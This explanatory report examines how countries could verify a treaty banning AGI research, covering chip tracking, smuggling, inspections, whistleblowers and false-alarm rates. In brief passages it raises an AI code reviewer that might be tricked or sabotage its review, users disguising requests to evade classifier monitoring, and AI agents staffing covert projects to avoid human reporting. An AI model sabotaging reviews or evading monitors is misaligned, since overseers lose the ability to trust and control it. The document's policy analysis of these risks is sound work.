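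Most of the world's AI chips are in a fairly small number of large data centres, so inspectors could account for most of the computing power within days, even if they needed two years to find most of the clusters. But if a country had five million H100-equivalents and inspectors accounted for 99% of them, the remaining 50,000, gathered in one place, could pass the treaty's limit in under six hours. That many chips in one place would probably be visible, so the owner would have to either risk detection or spread them out and work more slowly.

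### Chips that have already gone missing

Scher and colleagues write that smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and one million H100s into China despite American export controls. They do not explain the estimate.

The evidence from American courts is firmer but covers fewer chips. *Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China* (Dennis, 2026) describes four federal cases since 2025 in which prosecutors traced hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips through shell companies and false paperwork. At the 2025 price, $100 million buys about 3,200 H100s, so these cases probably involve between several thousand and a few tens of thousands of chips. If the lower estimate of 100,000 smuggled chips is right, prosecutors have traced only a minority of them. Dennis also notes that the agency that polices the trade has very little money for the task.

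In October, *NVIDIA's smuggling problem is getting worse* (Dent, 2026) reported that American officials had also found gaps in Nvidia's own checks. In November, 15 specialists in national security and AI policy asked the Justice Department to investigate whether Nvidia had kept selling to customers after seeing evidence that they were diverting chips to China. Nvidia did not respond to a request for comment, according to *DOJ urged to investigate Nvidia over China chip smuggling* (2026).

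Some chips may reach Chinese companies without anyone smuggling them. The CBS News investigation *2 California companies are buying Nvidia's most advanced chips* found that at least two of Nvidia's customers in California have Chinese owners. Some of these companies leased or sold chips to firms in Southeast Asia, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026). American officials worry about who owns or uses the chips. A Chinese-owned data centre in California would be less of a problem under a treaty that tracked where chips were, since inspectors could monitor it like any other.

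Smuggling is imperfect evidence of how a treaty would work, because China never agreed to the export controls and has given American investigators little help. Under a treaty, the Chinese government would have promised to find and register the smuggled chips. There would also be a record of each new chip's location, which does not exist today. But smuggled chips would be especially useful to a government that wanted a secret project, because the seller's records point to the wrong country. The United States might then suspect China of hiding a million chips when it had hidden none, and China would find it very hard to prove its innocence.

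### Training spread over many sites

Limits on cluster size work best if developers have to put all the chips for a training run in one place. For years they mostly had to, because chips exchange a lot of data during training and long-distance connections are slow. That constraint is weakening. Google said in 2023 that it had trained its largest Gemini model across several data centres, although it had very fast connections between them.

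In 2024 the start-up Prime Intellect trained a model with 10 billion parameters, INTELLECT-1, on up to 112 H100s at sites on three continents. Despite the distance, the chips spent about 83% of their time computing. The run took about 6 × 10²² operations, which is six times the draft treaty's approval threshold but only a sixteenth of the amount the treaty forbids. The method may not work as well for a model that needs a thousand times as much computation, because larger models have more parameters to exchange and more sites mean more failures. Harack and colleagues nevertheless assume, as a precaution, that it will.

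If they are right, 50 clusters of 16 chips could together reach 10²⁴ operations in about 15 days, or 18 days at INTELLECT-1's efficiency. The draft treaty would still forbid this, because it counts chips working together as one cluster, wherever they are. But inspectors would have to find 50 small sites, or notice the traffic between them, instead of looking for one building with 800 chips. However, buying 800 chips and maintaining them at 50 addresses would involve more sellers and technicians who could report the project. A government could manage such a project much more easily than a small group.

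### What inspectors could learn inside a data centre

The draft treaty lets companies keep running existing models, so once inspectors have found a data centre, they have to check whether its chips are running models or training them. One way to limit training is to connect the chips with slow cables. With the algorithms of 2025, training needs much faster connections between chips than running a model does, so the chips could answer users' questions but could not train a large model efficiently. Better methods for training over slow connections would weaken this restriction.

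A more flexible approach is to let the operator declare every job and then check the declarations. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, describe three ways to do this with hardware:

- Security features inside the chips could record what they run. This could reveal the most, but inspectors would have to trust the company that made the chips.
- Devices on the cables between chips could copy the traffic, and inspectors could check whether it matched the declared job.
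- Power meters and other sensors could estimate how much work the chips had done in total. Inspectors would rerun samples of the declared jobs on computers they trusted, and then check whether the declared jobs added up to the total.

The last method resembles nuclear material accountancy, with computation in place of plutonium. If the declared jobs account for only 80% of the computation, the operator has to explain the rest. An operator might invent jobs to fill the gap or overstate how much computation the real ones needed, and Baker and colleagues list both as unsolved problems. They found a plausible answer to every difficulty they identified, but they expect that cheats could get around the hardware methods until engineers have built and attacked working versions. Whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence need much less preparation, so governments would probably have to rely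 mostly on them at first.

Harack and colleagues expect governments to need a few years of serious effort before they can verify such rules. They think engineers might develop and install devices outside the chips in as little as several months. New features inside the chips would take several years to spread, and nobody can check the whole structure of a finished advanced chip without destroying it. A treaty signed soon would therefore begin before the best inspection tools were ready. To make up for this, the draft would keep inspectors on site continuously and, where even that is not enough, have the chips switched off. Inspectors can easily verify that a chip is off, but then nobody benefits from it.

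The price of inspection is partly a loss of secrecy. A data centre may hold trade secrets, medical records or military plans, and an army might not want a rival to know even where its chips are. Harack and colleagues propose a way for inspectors to check a job without seeing it:

1. While a job runs, the hardware produces a short code, called a cryptographic commitment, from the data and the program. The code reveals nothing about them, but the operator cannot later substitute different ones without changing it.
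2. The operator later loads the real data and program into a neutral data centre, which both countries have built and inspected.
3. A program there confirms that they match the code and checks whether the job broke the rules.
4. The inspectors learn only the result.

Each part of this system uses fairly mature technology, but nobody has run such a system between rival states, and each state would have to trust that the other's hackers couldn't break into the neutral data centre. For sensitive military and intelligence sites, the draft treaty allows more automated checks and less access for foreign inspectors. Scher and colleagues admit that this could look unfair. It could also make those sites the obvious places to hide a forbidden project.

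Baker and colleagues warn that inspections could also concentrate power, especially if the same device could switch off another country's chips. They suggest requiring several parties to approve any such action. The draft treaty allows remote deactivation, which the United States and China would control through the Executive Council.

Even perfect inspections would not stop a government from expelling the inspectors. With 100,000 H100s, it could then complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations, about five times GPT-4's estimated total, in 12 days. That is close to the 7 to 10 days that the IAEA estimates it takes to make bomb parts from plutonium metal. Scher and colleagues considered destroying the world's AI chips, after which a country might need a decade or more to rebuild. They decided against it because people could no longer use existing AI, so their plan relies on other countries responding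 very quickly.

### How many chips a new idea needs

The methods that Baker and colleagues study apply to projects that use thousands of chips for months. Research on algorithms often needs far fewer. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) tried to measure how many. He is a researcher at MIRI and helped write the draft treaty, which restricts research as well as chips, so his results support his institute's position. But he took his data from published papers, which others can check.

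Barnett listed 36 innovations used to train the leading open models Llama 3, from Meta, and DeepSeek-V3, from China, or their predecessors. For each one, he added up the computation used in all the experiments in the paper that introduced it and recorded the capacity of the hardware. He then counted how many of the innovations would have been possible under various limits. A limit of eight H100 chips would have ruled out only about half, as would a limit equal to the computation used to train GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model.

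The transformer was among the innovations that needed the least computation. All the experiments in the original paper took about 4 × 10¹⁹ operations, which 16 H100s could perform in about 42 minutes. The researchers used a machine with eight older chips that together had less than a tenth of the capacity of one H100. Nine of the 36 innovations needed almost no computation in total. Many of these were faster ways to do the same arithmetic, so their inventors could show that they worked without training a whole model. But some needed many chips for a short time. ZeRO, a method for dividing a model among many chips, used hardware equal to about 50 H100s.

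Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, calls a cluster of eight H100s "effectively undetectable" because he knows of no method that could reliably find all clusters of that size. The draft treaty would also allow such a cluster. A researcher could therefore work on about half of Barnett's innovations without using enough chips to prompt an inspection.

Barnett's figures could be too low, because papers usually leave out failed experiments and he did not count later work that tested the ideas on larger models. He also had no data on the secret methods of companies such as OpenAI and Google. But the researchers were not trying to save computation, and many of them could probably have used less or run fewer chips for longer.

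The computing requirements are also rising. Among innovations that used a significant amount of computation, the total grew about 2.5-fold a year, and hardware capacity about doubled each year. If those trends continued, a typical innovation in 2028 would take 1,000 H100s and 10²⁴ operations, which would break the draft treaty's rules. This growth may mean that the easy ideas are running out, or that companies with more chips simply run bigger experiments. The difference would matter under a ban, because researchers can give up large experiments that are merely convenient.

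### Ideas that pay off only at large scale

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) gives a reason to think chip limits would slow research more than Barnett's count suggests. The team started from an earlier estimate that better algorithms had made language-model training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023, and tried to find out which algorithms were responsible.

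The researchers first took a small, modern transformer, replaced its newer parts with older ones, and measured how much more computation it needed to reach the same performance. Together, the changes they tested, including the move from an older kind of network called an LSTM, made training only 7.9 times more efficient. Even with estimates for improvements they could not test, the total gain for small models was less than 100-fold.

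They then trained LSTMs and transformers of several sizes. The bigger the training run, the larger the transformer's advantage. Extrapolating to a typical notable model of 2023, they estimated that switching from LSTMs to early transformers had saved a factor of 352. A better rule for dividing computation between a larger network and more data, known as Chinchilla scaling, saved another 3.7. These two changes made up 88% of the progress they could explain, measured on a logarithmic scale. (Their total was a factor of 3,360, so they could not account for all of the original 22,000.)

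Gundlach and colleagues conclude that a limit on computation could make it harder both to discover innovations that work best at large scale and to benefit from them. An idea that looks mediocre on eight chips might be excellent on 8,000, and researchers limited to eight would never find out. Scher points out that engineers at AI companies see many ideas succeed in small experiments and fail in large ones. Anyone who wants to learn which ideas work at scale has to use more chips, which makes them easier to detect.

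Small experiments were enough to reveal the transformer's advantage. It was already several times more efficient than the LSTM in the smallest comparison, and its inventors noticed this with very modest hardware. The Chinchilla scaling rule is a better example of an idea that small experiments would miss. OpenAI researchers had recommended a different rule in 2020, partly because they had studied models that were too small, and the two rules gave similar results at that size. DeepMind researchers published the correction in 2022, after training more than 400 models, some with over 16 billion parameters. They also tested it on a model whose training took nearly 6 × 10²³ operations, enough to require approval under the draft treaty.

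Gundlach and colleagues trained transformers with at most 29 million parameters, so the factor of 352 depends on extending a trend far beyond their data. They also left out the reasoning models and reinforcement learning that have driven much of the progress since 2023.

The past may also be a poor guide to research under a ban. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) accepts that algorithmic progress has mostly helped large training runs, but suggests that developers looked for algorithms that help large runs because they expected to have more chips every year. With a fixed supply, they would have more reason to look for algorithms that help small runs. Barnett expects much the same. Most of the field's brightest researchers have spent the past decade studying what they could do with more computation rather than less.

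The evidence suggests that chip limits would restrict the later stages of research more than the earlier ones. A secret group could probably keep producing ideas, but it would struggle to tell which of them mattered for frontier models. This would slow progress considerably but not stop it.

### How a fixed limit decays

If the computation needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year, the rate Scher and colleagues use, it falls by a factor of 27 in three years. A developer could then use 10²⁴ operations, the most the draft treaty allows, to build a model that would take 2.7 × 10²⁵ with today's methods. The larger figure is above the level at which the European Union presumes that a model poses a systemic risk.

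Gundlach and colleagues' results suggest that much of that rate came from the growth of training runs. They estimate gains of about 2.1-fold a year for developers who kept adding chips. For small models, the total gain was less than 100-fold over 11 years, or at most about 1.5-fold a year. They measured this slower rate on models trained with about a billionth of the compute the treaty allows, so it is only a rough guide to progress under a ban.

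The next table shows how much the rate matters. Its last column gives the time until 16 H100s, used secretly for a year (about 5 × 10²³ operations), could match a run that takes 10²⁶ operations today.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Gain after 3 years | Gain after 10 years | Wait until 16 hidden chips match a 10²⁶ run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 27 | 59,000 | About 5 years |
| 2.1-fold | 9 | 1,700 | About 7 years |
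| 1.5-fold | 3.4 | 58 | About 13 years |

Prices can fall much faster than this, because they depend on more than training. If the price of reaching a given benchmark score fell 13-fold a year, it would be a mistake to apply that rate, a factor of about 2,200 over three years, to the treaty's limits. The price would also reflect cheaper hardware and more efficient ways to run models. Developers can even make a model cheaper to run by using more computation to train it, for example by training a small model for longer. A falling price matters more once a finished model exists, because if a forbidden model leaked, people might soon be able to run it on far fewer chips.

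If the authorities lowered the 16-chip rule to keep pace with the threefold rate, it would fall to a single H100 after about two and a half years, or after nearly seven years at the 1.5-fold rate. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) similarly concludes that developers with few chips fall behind for a while but eventually catch up, as long as shared progress in algorithms does not stop completely.

Scher and colleagues want a halt that could last for decades. At any of these rates, counting chips would not be enough to sustain it unless governments also kept most people from publishing or using better algorithms. A ban on chips without a ban on research could still delay AGI by several years. The slower rate is more plausible if the chip limits make large experiments impossible.

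## How inspectors could check on research itself

Limits on chips become less effective every year that research continues, so a lasting ban would need inspectors who can find out what researchers are working on. Scher's June 2026 study of how they could do this is probably the most detailed. It uses MIRI's draft treaty, which Scher co-wrote, as its framework, but leaves open the hard question of which research the treaty should prohibit.

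### Who might break the rule

Scher has three kinds of violator in mind:

- A government might run a secret Manhattan Project for superintelligence, with excellent security and data centres that inspectors do not know exist.
- An established developer such as OpenAI or DeepSeek has great expertise but generally obeys the law. Under the treaty, it could keep running its existing models but would have to stop improving them.
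- Rogue academics and others with few resources might carry on for ideological reasons. Scher expects them to progress slowly, if at all, unless they discover a new approach to AI.

Inspectors know where OpenAI is and mainly have to check what its staff are doing. With a secret project, they first have to discover that there is one. Scher therefore sorts his 28 mechanisms by what they target:

| Target | Number | Examples |
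|---|---|---|
| Covert projects | 8 | Whistleblowers, spying, interviews, search warrants, sting operations |
| Declared high-risk organisations | 12 | Automated code review, resident auditors, approval of research plans, signed statements from several employees |
| Declared chips | 5 | Review of training code and data, monitoring of what AI models are asked to do |
| Spread of tools and knowledge | 3 | Preventing the development or theft of models that can do AI research, keeping today's methods secret |

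Five of the 28, including all three that limit the spread of tools and knowledge, are not verification in the usual sense, but Scher includes them because they would give governments more confidence that others were complying.

### How many people inspectors would have to watch

Article IX of the draft treaty would have an agency in each country get to know researchers who work near the forbidden area, explain the rules to them, and penalise those who broke them. To check that each country was doing this, American and Chinese officials could interview researchers, track where they worked, and place auditors in selected organisations.

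Scher and colleagues take the idea of tracking jobs from the International Science and Technology Center, founded in 1994 to give former Soviet weapons scientists peaceful work. A ban on AGI research would also put many specialists out of a job, and those with a good salary elsewhere would have less reason to join a secret project. Penalties might have to be severe, and Scher and colleagues suggest that governments consider treating a deliberate attempt to build superintelligence as a crime against humanity.

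One estimate puts the technical staff of the top AI companies at about 5,000. It adds up the contributors listed for six models, including GPT-5 (470 people), Gemini 1.5 (1,135) and DeepSeek-V3 (199), then roughly doubles the total of 2,708 to allow for companies such as Anthropic and xAI, which publish too little to count. Far fewer people may be essential. In a 2025 interview, David Luan, who led Amazon's AGI laboratory, said there were fewer than 150 people he would trust to build a frontier model with a huge computing budget.

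The number of people grows quickly beyond the top companies. About 70,000 people attend the leading AI conferences, about a million work for the main chip companies, and millions or tens of millions have at least basic technical knowledge of AI. Scher thinks a reasonable overall estimate of the people who matter for frontier research is tens of thousands.

Governments can keep records on that many people. The United States already vets roughly four million people who hold security clearances. But those people agreed to the checks in return for a job, whereas many AI researchers would be checked because of work that was legal when they did it. The estimate also covers only people with the skills to advance today's methods, so it might miss someone with an entirely different approach.

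### Whistleblowers

Under the draft treaty, anyone with inside knowledge, including a supplier or a contractor, could report hidden chips or forbidden research to the treaty's technical body, anonymously if they wished. Members could not punish them, and confidentiality agreements would not bind them. Members would also offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families. The United States has precedents for this. A 1949 law let the CIA bring in up to 100 defectors a year with their immediate families, and a 1992 law set aside up to 750 visas for scientists from the former Soviet Union with weapons expertise and other advanced skills.

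Scher puts whistleblowers first on his list of ways to detect covert projects and suggests strong incentives for them. His model is the SEC, the American financial regulator, which gives informants 10–30% of the penalties it collects from their tips. It has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Rewards would be harder to fund under an AGI treaty, because exposing a foreign government's secret laboratory might not bring in any fines. Scher and colleagues also warn that governments may see rewards as paying their citizens to betray them.

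A government could try to block an employee's messages or watch who visits the inspectors. Baker and colleagues suggest that all employees meet the inspectors for the same length of time, so that a whistleblower's visit does not stand out. They also worry that employees may know too little to recognise a violation. A technician who cools the chips, for example, may not know what they are computing. The two sides could reassure governments worried about theft by agreeing in advance that whistleblowers may describe a violation but not hand over models, data or code.

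A large project is hard to keep secret because only one participant has to report it. If each of 50 participants independently has a 5% chance of doing so, the chance that at least one does is 92% (1 − 0.95^50). But a government would choose people it trusted and frighten the rest, so the real chance could be far lower. The Soviet biological weapons programme employed tens of thousands of people, yet its scale stayed hidden until Vladimir Pasechnik, one of its scientists, defected in 1989.

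### Interviews with researchers

Inspectors could also question researchers who have not volunteered information, asking what they had worked on since the ban began and comparing their answers with colleagues' accounts, employment records and publications. This might reveal that several specialists in the same field had taken jobs they could not describe. The Chemical Weapons Convention already gives its inspectors the right to interview staff at the sites they visit.

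Researchers can lie in interviews. The draft treaty would let an official from the researcher's own country supervise the interview to prevent mistreatment, but few researchers would accuse their government in front of one of its officials.

Scher proposes research into better lie detection. The CIA and the National Security Agency require polygraph tests for their staff, but scientists have not shown that the tests are reliable for screening. The US National Research Council illustrated the problem in 2003 with an imaginary agency of 10,000 employees, ten of them spies. A polygraph set to catch eight of the spies would also flag about 1,600 loyal employees. Scher thinks even a weak signal could be a useful reason to investigate further, but investigators in this example would have to clear all of those loyal employees.

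### Challenge inspections

A country that suspected a site in another country could ask for a challenge inspection. Once the Executive Council approved the request, the host would have 24 hours to let inspectors in. Meanwhile, foreign officials could watch the site and search people and vehicles leaving it. Both countries would have approved the inspectors, who would look for evidence of prohibited work and report only what was relevant to the treaty. Each country would have to accept up to 20 such inspections a year.

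Scher would add search warrants for files and computers, perhaps approved by an international judge whom the host country had accepted. Research is difficult to do from memory, so a search might find notes and experiment records even if the chips were switched off. But 24 hours is a long time in which to hide or delete digital evidence, so it suits searches for a chemical plant or a large hall full of chips better than searches for a few files.

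The precedent is again the Chemical Weapons Convention, which lets members demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member country, and that country has no right to refuse. No member has ever used this power. A government that demanded an inspection and found nothing would look foolish or hostile, and might also reveal how its spies came to suspect the site.

Inspections would be easier to block under MIRI's draft than under the Chemical Weapons Convention. A chemical weapons inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the convention's executive council vote to stop it. An AI inspection would need the consent of every member of the draft's Executive Council, so the United States or China could block an inspection of its own sites. The other country would probably treat a refusal as a sign of guilt, though a country might also refuse in order to protect an unrelated military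 secret.

### Automated reviews of code, training and requests

Scher prefers automated checks for companies that have declared themselves. An AI system could read all of a company's code, experiment logs and research documents, and report only apparent violations, such as a program that contains a new training algorithm. Inspectors would not see the rest, so the company could keep its trade secrets. Programmers already use similar tools to find bugs and security flaws.

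Inspectors would need proof that the AI reviewer had read everything it should. They would also have to trust its judgement, and Scher warns that someone might trick it or that it might sabotage the review. The United States and China would have to agree on a reviewer too, and neither is likely to let the other's AI read its companies' code.

In a separate check, companies would submit the code for training runs on monitored chips, and reviewers would look for relevant methods that nobody had publicly described. Scher rates this check highly because a secret group that invented a better method on a few hidden chips would want a large cluster to exploit it, and inspectors would be monitoring nearly all large clusters. If the method then appeared in a declared training run, inspectors would have evidence of forbidden research without having seen it happen.

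Scher cites no precedent for this, but nuclear inspectors reason similarly when they find a uranium particle more enriched than a plant has declared. An unfamiliar training method would be harder to interpret than the particle, because someone might have found the method by accident or while working on a permitted medical model. Inspectors also could not use the check to learn about training on chips they had not found.

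Inspectors could also monitor what people ask AI models to do. Programs called classifiers would check the requests, the models' answers and the models' use of other software for signs of forbidden research. AI companies already use classifiers to detect other misuse, such as attempts to make biological weapons. Scher thinks the companies could check for AI research fairly easily, but would find it much harder to prove to outsiders that they were monitoring everything. Users might also disguise their requests. And because running a model takes relatively few chips, the method would give high confidence only if it covered virtually every relevant cluster.

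This kind of monitoring would also affect far more people than the 70,000 researchers. A student who asks a chatbot for help with a machine-learning assignment might use many of the same words as someone designing a better training method.

### What outsiders learned inside Anthropic

Scher's list also includes full-time auditors, like the resident inspectors the American nuclear regulator has kept at the country's nuclear power plants since 1978. Anthropic says in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it plans to embed evaluators from several outside organisations and give them access comparable to that of its own risk-assessment teams.

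METR has already tried a more limited version. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR staff studied extensive private data on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. They were free to publish their main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence they had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to avoid helping other AI developers.

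Sharing evidence from inspections would be a serious problem under a treaty. An American auditor inside a Chinese laboratory might see enough to be convinced that it was complying, but the US government would want the evidence, which could also teach American companies how to build better models. The draft treaty limits inspectors' reports to what the Executive Council needs to know, but the council's members are the two countries most likely to benefit from each other's secrets.

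Access did not settle every question either. METR reports that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers on both sides were very uncertain how to put it together. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the mid-July models were low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. If friendly evaluators with unusual access cannot be sure whether a company has crossed its own threshold, rival governments will often disagree about whether a treaty's threshold has been crossed.

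### What 1,400 false alarms would do

Suppose that 50 of the 70,000 people who attend AI conferences are doing forbidden research. Suppose also that a screening system using interviews, employment records and monitoring of work computers flags 90% of violators and 2% of innocent people, which would be very good for such a system.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violators | 45 | 5 | 50 |
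| Innocent people | 1,399 | 68,551 | 69,950 |
| Total | 1,444 | 68,556 | 70,000 |

Only about 3% of the people flagged are violators, because the innocent group is so large. If inspectors could narrow the search to 5,000 people, including all 50 violators, they would get only 99 false alarms, compared with about 100,000 if they screened five million people.

A second screen would help a lot if its errors were unrelated to those of the first. With the same accuracy, it would still flag about 41 violators and 28 innocent people, but miss another four or five violators. In practice the errors would overlap. An innocent scientist who works on efficient training for medical models and has former colleagues in a suspect laboratory might look suspicious on every test.

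A government could also learn very little from the number of alarms about whether its rival was cheating. If nobody were breaking the rules, the system would still flag about 1,400 people, and chance alone would often move that figure up or down by about 40. A government that saw 1,444 alarms could not tell whether there were 50 violators or chance had produced more false alarms than usual. Suspicious officials could point to hundreds of unresolved cases, while officials who wanted to preserve the treaty could correctly reply that nearly all such cases are innocent.

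AI companies already face a similar problem with their own systems. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, Anthropic's monitoring of its AI agents flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further checks, and about 50 of the most serious go to human reviewers. That may work well for a company that trusts its own filter, but a rival government would have to trust that the other roughly 99,950 transcripts were harmless, or ask to read them.

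A false alarm could lead to questioning, a search of the person's computers or the loss of their job. If the system screened everyone once a year and its errors were random, about 18% of innocent researchers, nearly 13,000 people, would be flagged at least once in ten years. An American judge would also be unlikely to grant a search warrant based on a 3% chance of guilt, so investigators would need other evidence or much broader powers.

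Some researchers would probably also face more suspicion than others. Between 2018 and 2022, the US Justice Department's China Initiative investigated economic espionage and undisclosed research ties to China. Several cases against scientists of Chinese origin collapsed, including one against an MIT professor, in which prosecutors dropped all charges a year after his arrest. If American officials had to look for secret work on behalf of Beijing under a treaty, they could easily repeat this pattern, and Chinese researchers with American contacts would have reason to fear similar treatment.

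Scher warns that governments could misuse his mechanisms for political repression, excessive surveillance or the suppression of legitimate research. He considers whistleblower channels low-risk but says other mechanisms would need extreme care. Scher and colleagues accept that their treaty could help authoritarian governments, but they think the current course is far worse because it could leave one to ten people in control of a superintelligence. They propose narrow powers, transparency and control by several countries.

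This is a good reply for someone who shares their view of the danger, but a weaker one for a citizen who thinks superintelligence is distant and whose government wants to read researchers' files now. The transparency they propose also conflicts with the secrecy that inspectors need. But some of the least intrusive checks are among the most useful. A government could begin with whistleblower protection, rules for declared laboratories and reviews of large training runs, and use personal surveillance only where it had specific grounds.

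### When AI does the research

Most of these methods depend on research needing people, who can be interviewed, tempted or overheard. That need was already weakening in 2026. In August, Claude "led" about 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February, according to IT之家. "Led" means that Claude did most of the work while people gave high-level instructions and supervised. Claude was at least a collaborator on over 90% of the work but ran none of it entirely alone. Anthropic based these figures on about 15,000 tasks graded by Claude, so they are only a rough guide.

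About 30,000 AI agents were working at Anthropic at the same time in August, according to 杨 in *Claude已“主导”Anthropic 26% AI研发工作，3万Agent同时上岗，RSI仍未实现*. That is six times the estimated technical staff of all the top AI companies combined, although one agent is not equivalent to one researcher.

OpenAI announced in September that it had built an "automated research intern", which can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives March 2028 as the target for a full automated researcher, and says people still set priorities and decide which results to pursue. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that by November the company's agents were completing 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours without help, but failed 75% of complex coding tasks related to running models.

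More AI work does not necessarily mean proportionally more discoveries. OpenAI's agents did 3.1 workdays for every human workday, but eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* notes that the company had not shown a 3.1-fold rise in scientific output. OpenAI's researchers ran a record number of experiments, but they also had many more chips.

A small experiment gives a better idea of what a covert project might do. In April, nine Claude agents worked on an AI safety problem for a combined 800 hours, using about $18,000 of computing. They closed 97% of the gap between a weak baseline and the best achievable result, while two human researchers closed 23% in a week, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. People had chosen the problem, and it had a clear score, which suits AI agents. If an H100 rents for about $3 an hour, $18,000 buys 6,000 hours. The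 16 chips that the draft treaty leaves unmonitored could supply that in about 16 days.

If each researcher on a secret project had a 5% chance of reporting it, replacing 45 of the 50 researchers with AI would cut the chance that anyone did from 92% to 23%. A researcher might report the project to get asylum for their family, a motive the AI would not have. There would also be fewer salaries, job changes and conversations for spies to notice. The project would still need chips and a copy of a capable model.

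Automation would also make some inspections easier. Scher points out that closely monitoring AI systems raises fewer legal and moral objections than closely monitoring people. A declared company can also keep a complete record of the requests and answers in an agent's work. Automated research could therefore be easier to check than human research if it runs on chips that inspectors control, but much harder to detect if it runs anywhere else.

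Scher would therefore try to stop models that can do AI research from being built or stolen. For example, a treaty might limit code to 5% of a new model's training data and require the model to score below a set level on tests of AI research. But a low score would not prove that the model lacked the ability to do AI research, and the rule would come too late for models that already have it. Scher also doubts that any company's security could keep out a determined, well-funded state.

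The draft treaty that Scher and colleagues wrote in 2025 let people keep using existing models and concentrated on preventing new training, because they thought those models could not yet do much to advance superintelligence. They warned that this assumption would fail if AI learned to do AI research. The figures from Anthropic and OpenAI suggest that a treaty signed now would have to provide for monitoring what models do as well as how developers train them. Inspectors would need to check many more computers and much more private information than under the original plan.

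### The problem of hidden data centres

Scher is uncertain how well countries could verify a research ban and sees reasons for both optimism and pessimism. Relatively few people can advance frontier AI today, most of them obey the law, and many ideas need large experiments before anyone knows whether they work. Governments could also set up whistleblower channels and interviews almost immediately. But small experiments are very hard to detect, several of the best technical checks still need years of development, and automation is reducing the need for people.

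He considers secret data centres the hardest problem. Inspectors can review code, training runs and requests only on computers they know about. A government could use a hidden data centre to test new ideas and to run AI researchers that never appear in anyone's records. Until AI can do most of the research, such a project needs scarce experts, so inspectors could notice it through its people or its chips. After that, they could find it only through its chips.

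## What a partly obeyed ban would achieve

Even very good inspectors would probably miss some forbidden research. But police also fail to solve many murders and frauds, and hardly anyone thinks this is a reason to legalise them. Laws against these crimes are worth having because they make them rarer. A ban on AGI research could likewise be worth having even if it only slowed progress. Its value would depend on how much it slowed progress and on who continued the research.

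### Why people might obey a rule they could break

*What could a policy banning AGI look like?* (Benson-Tilsen, 2024) argues that making AGI research illegal would slow it down even if people could physically evade the ban. Researchers generally want to publish their ideas and want their society to see their work as good or at least harmless. Knowing that the FBI was looking for AGI projects might also discourage researchers, even if it could only charge them with some loosely related crime.

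Benson-Tilsen admits to knowing "roughly nothing about policy", but suggests two offences that would not require anyone to inspect code: paying someone to do a job whose description explicitly mentions making AGI, and conspiring to make it. If a company openly set out to build a nuclear bomb and blow up a city, the authorities would presumably shut it down long before it bought any uranium, even if its physicists had only done theory on a whiteboard.

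Computer crime gives mixed evidence. Benson-Tilsen says laws against hacking presumably stop some students from changing their grades, but notes that piracy is common. Pirates spend almost nothing, work alone and are rarely charged. A programmer testing a new training method on a few chips at home would be in much the same position. But a company building a frontier model needs investors, hundreds of employees and paying customers, and most of them would leave if the work became a crime.

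Scher informally estimates that total effort on frontier AI research would fall to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level. He calls the figure speculative and says it depends on how credible enforcement is. The draft treaty leaves penalties to each country, and he thinks they could include prison. He also expects investors to withdraw and the work to become strongly stigmatized.

Two of his proposed checks would add to the deterrent. If outside evaluators tested AI products for unexplained improvements, a company could not sell a secretly improved model without risking an investigation. And if police sometimes posed as recruiters for secret projects, a researcher who received a real offer would have to wonder whether it was a trap.

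His estimate seems plausible for companies and universities but less so for governments. The Soviet Union was expanding its biological weapons programme when it signed the treaty against such weapons. Even a large fall in the number of researchers could leave enough people to do the work. If the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, a 95% fall would leave 250. David Luan thought fewer than 150 people were good enough to build a frontier model.

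### How long the delay might last

A 95% cut in research effort might slow progress by less than 95%, because researchers often duplicate each other's work. A simple model assumes that speed varies as effort raised to some power. If the power is 1, 5% of the effort gives 5% of the speed, and work that would have taken 5 years takes 100. If the power is 0.5, the same 5% gives about 22% of the speed, and the work takes about 22 years. If it is 0.25, the 5% gives about 47% of the speed, and the work takes about 11 years.

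| Effort that remains | Time for 5 years' work, power 0.25 | Power 0.5 | Power 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 years | 16 years | 50 years |
| 5% | 11 years | 22 years | 100 years |
| 1% | 16 years | 50 years | 500 years |

These powers are assumptions, and the result depends more on them than on the true figure within Scher's range. The power would be low if researchers mostly duplicated each other's work, or if a few outstanding people made most of the discoveries and carried on in secret. It would also be low if researchers already had more ideas than chips to test them on, since losing most researchers would then make little difference. Scher notes that nobody has publicly established how far chips limit research. MIRI's draft would remove most of the chips as well as most of the researchers, which should lengthen the delay.

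Secrecy would make the work take even longer. The table counts everyone who carries on as one team, but people who are breaking the law cannot easily publish or share their findings. If the remaining 5% consisted of ten equal groups that shared nothing, each would have 0.5% of the original effort. With a power of 0.5, each group would need about 71 years instead of 22.

Automation would shorten the delay, because AI could do the work of researchers deterred by the threat of prison. Suppose the secret effort starts at 5% but doubles every two years as AI takes over more of the work. With a power of 0.5, the 22 years shrink to about 9. A ban that began after AI could do most AI research might therefore gain much less time than the table suggests.

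### Who would carry on

A law that prevents nine out of ten murders still saves nine out of ten potential victims. But a single successful project could defeat the purpose of a ban on AGI research, because a superintelligence that nobody could control might kill everyone.

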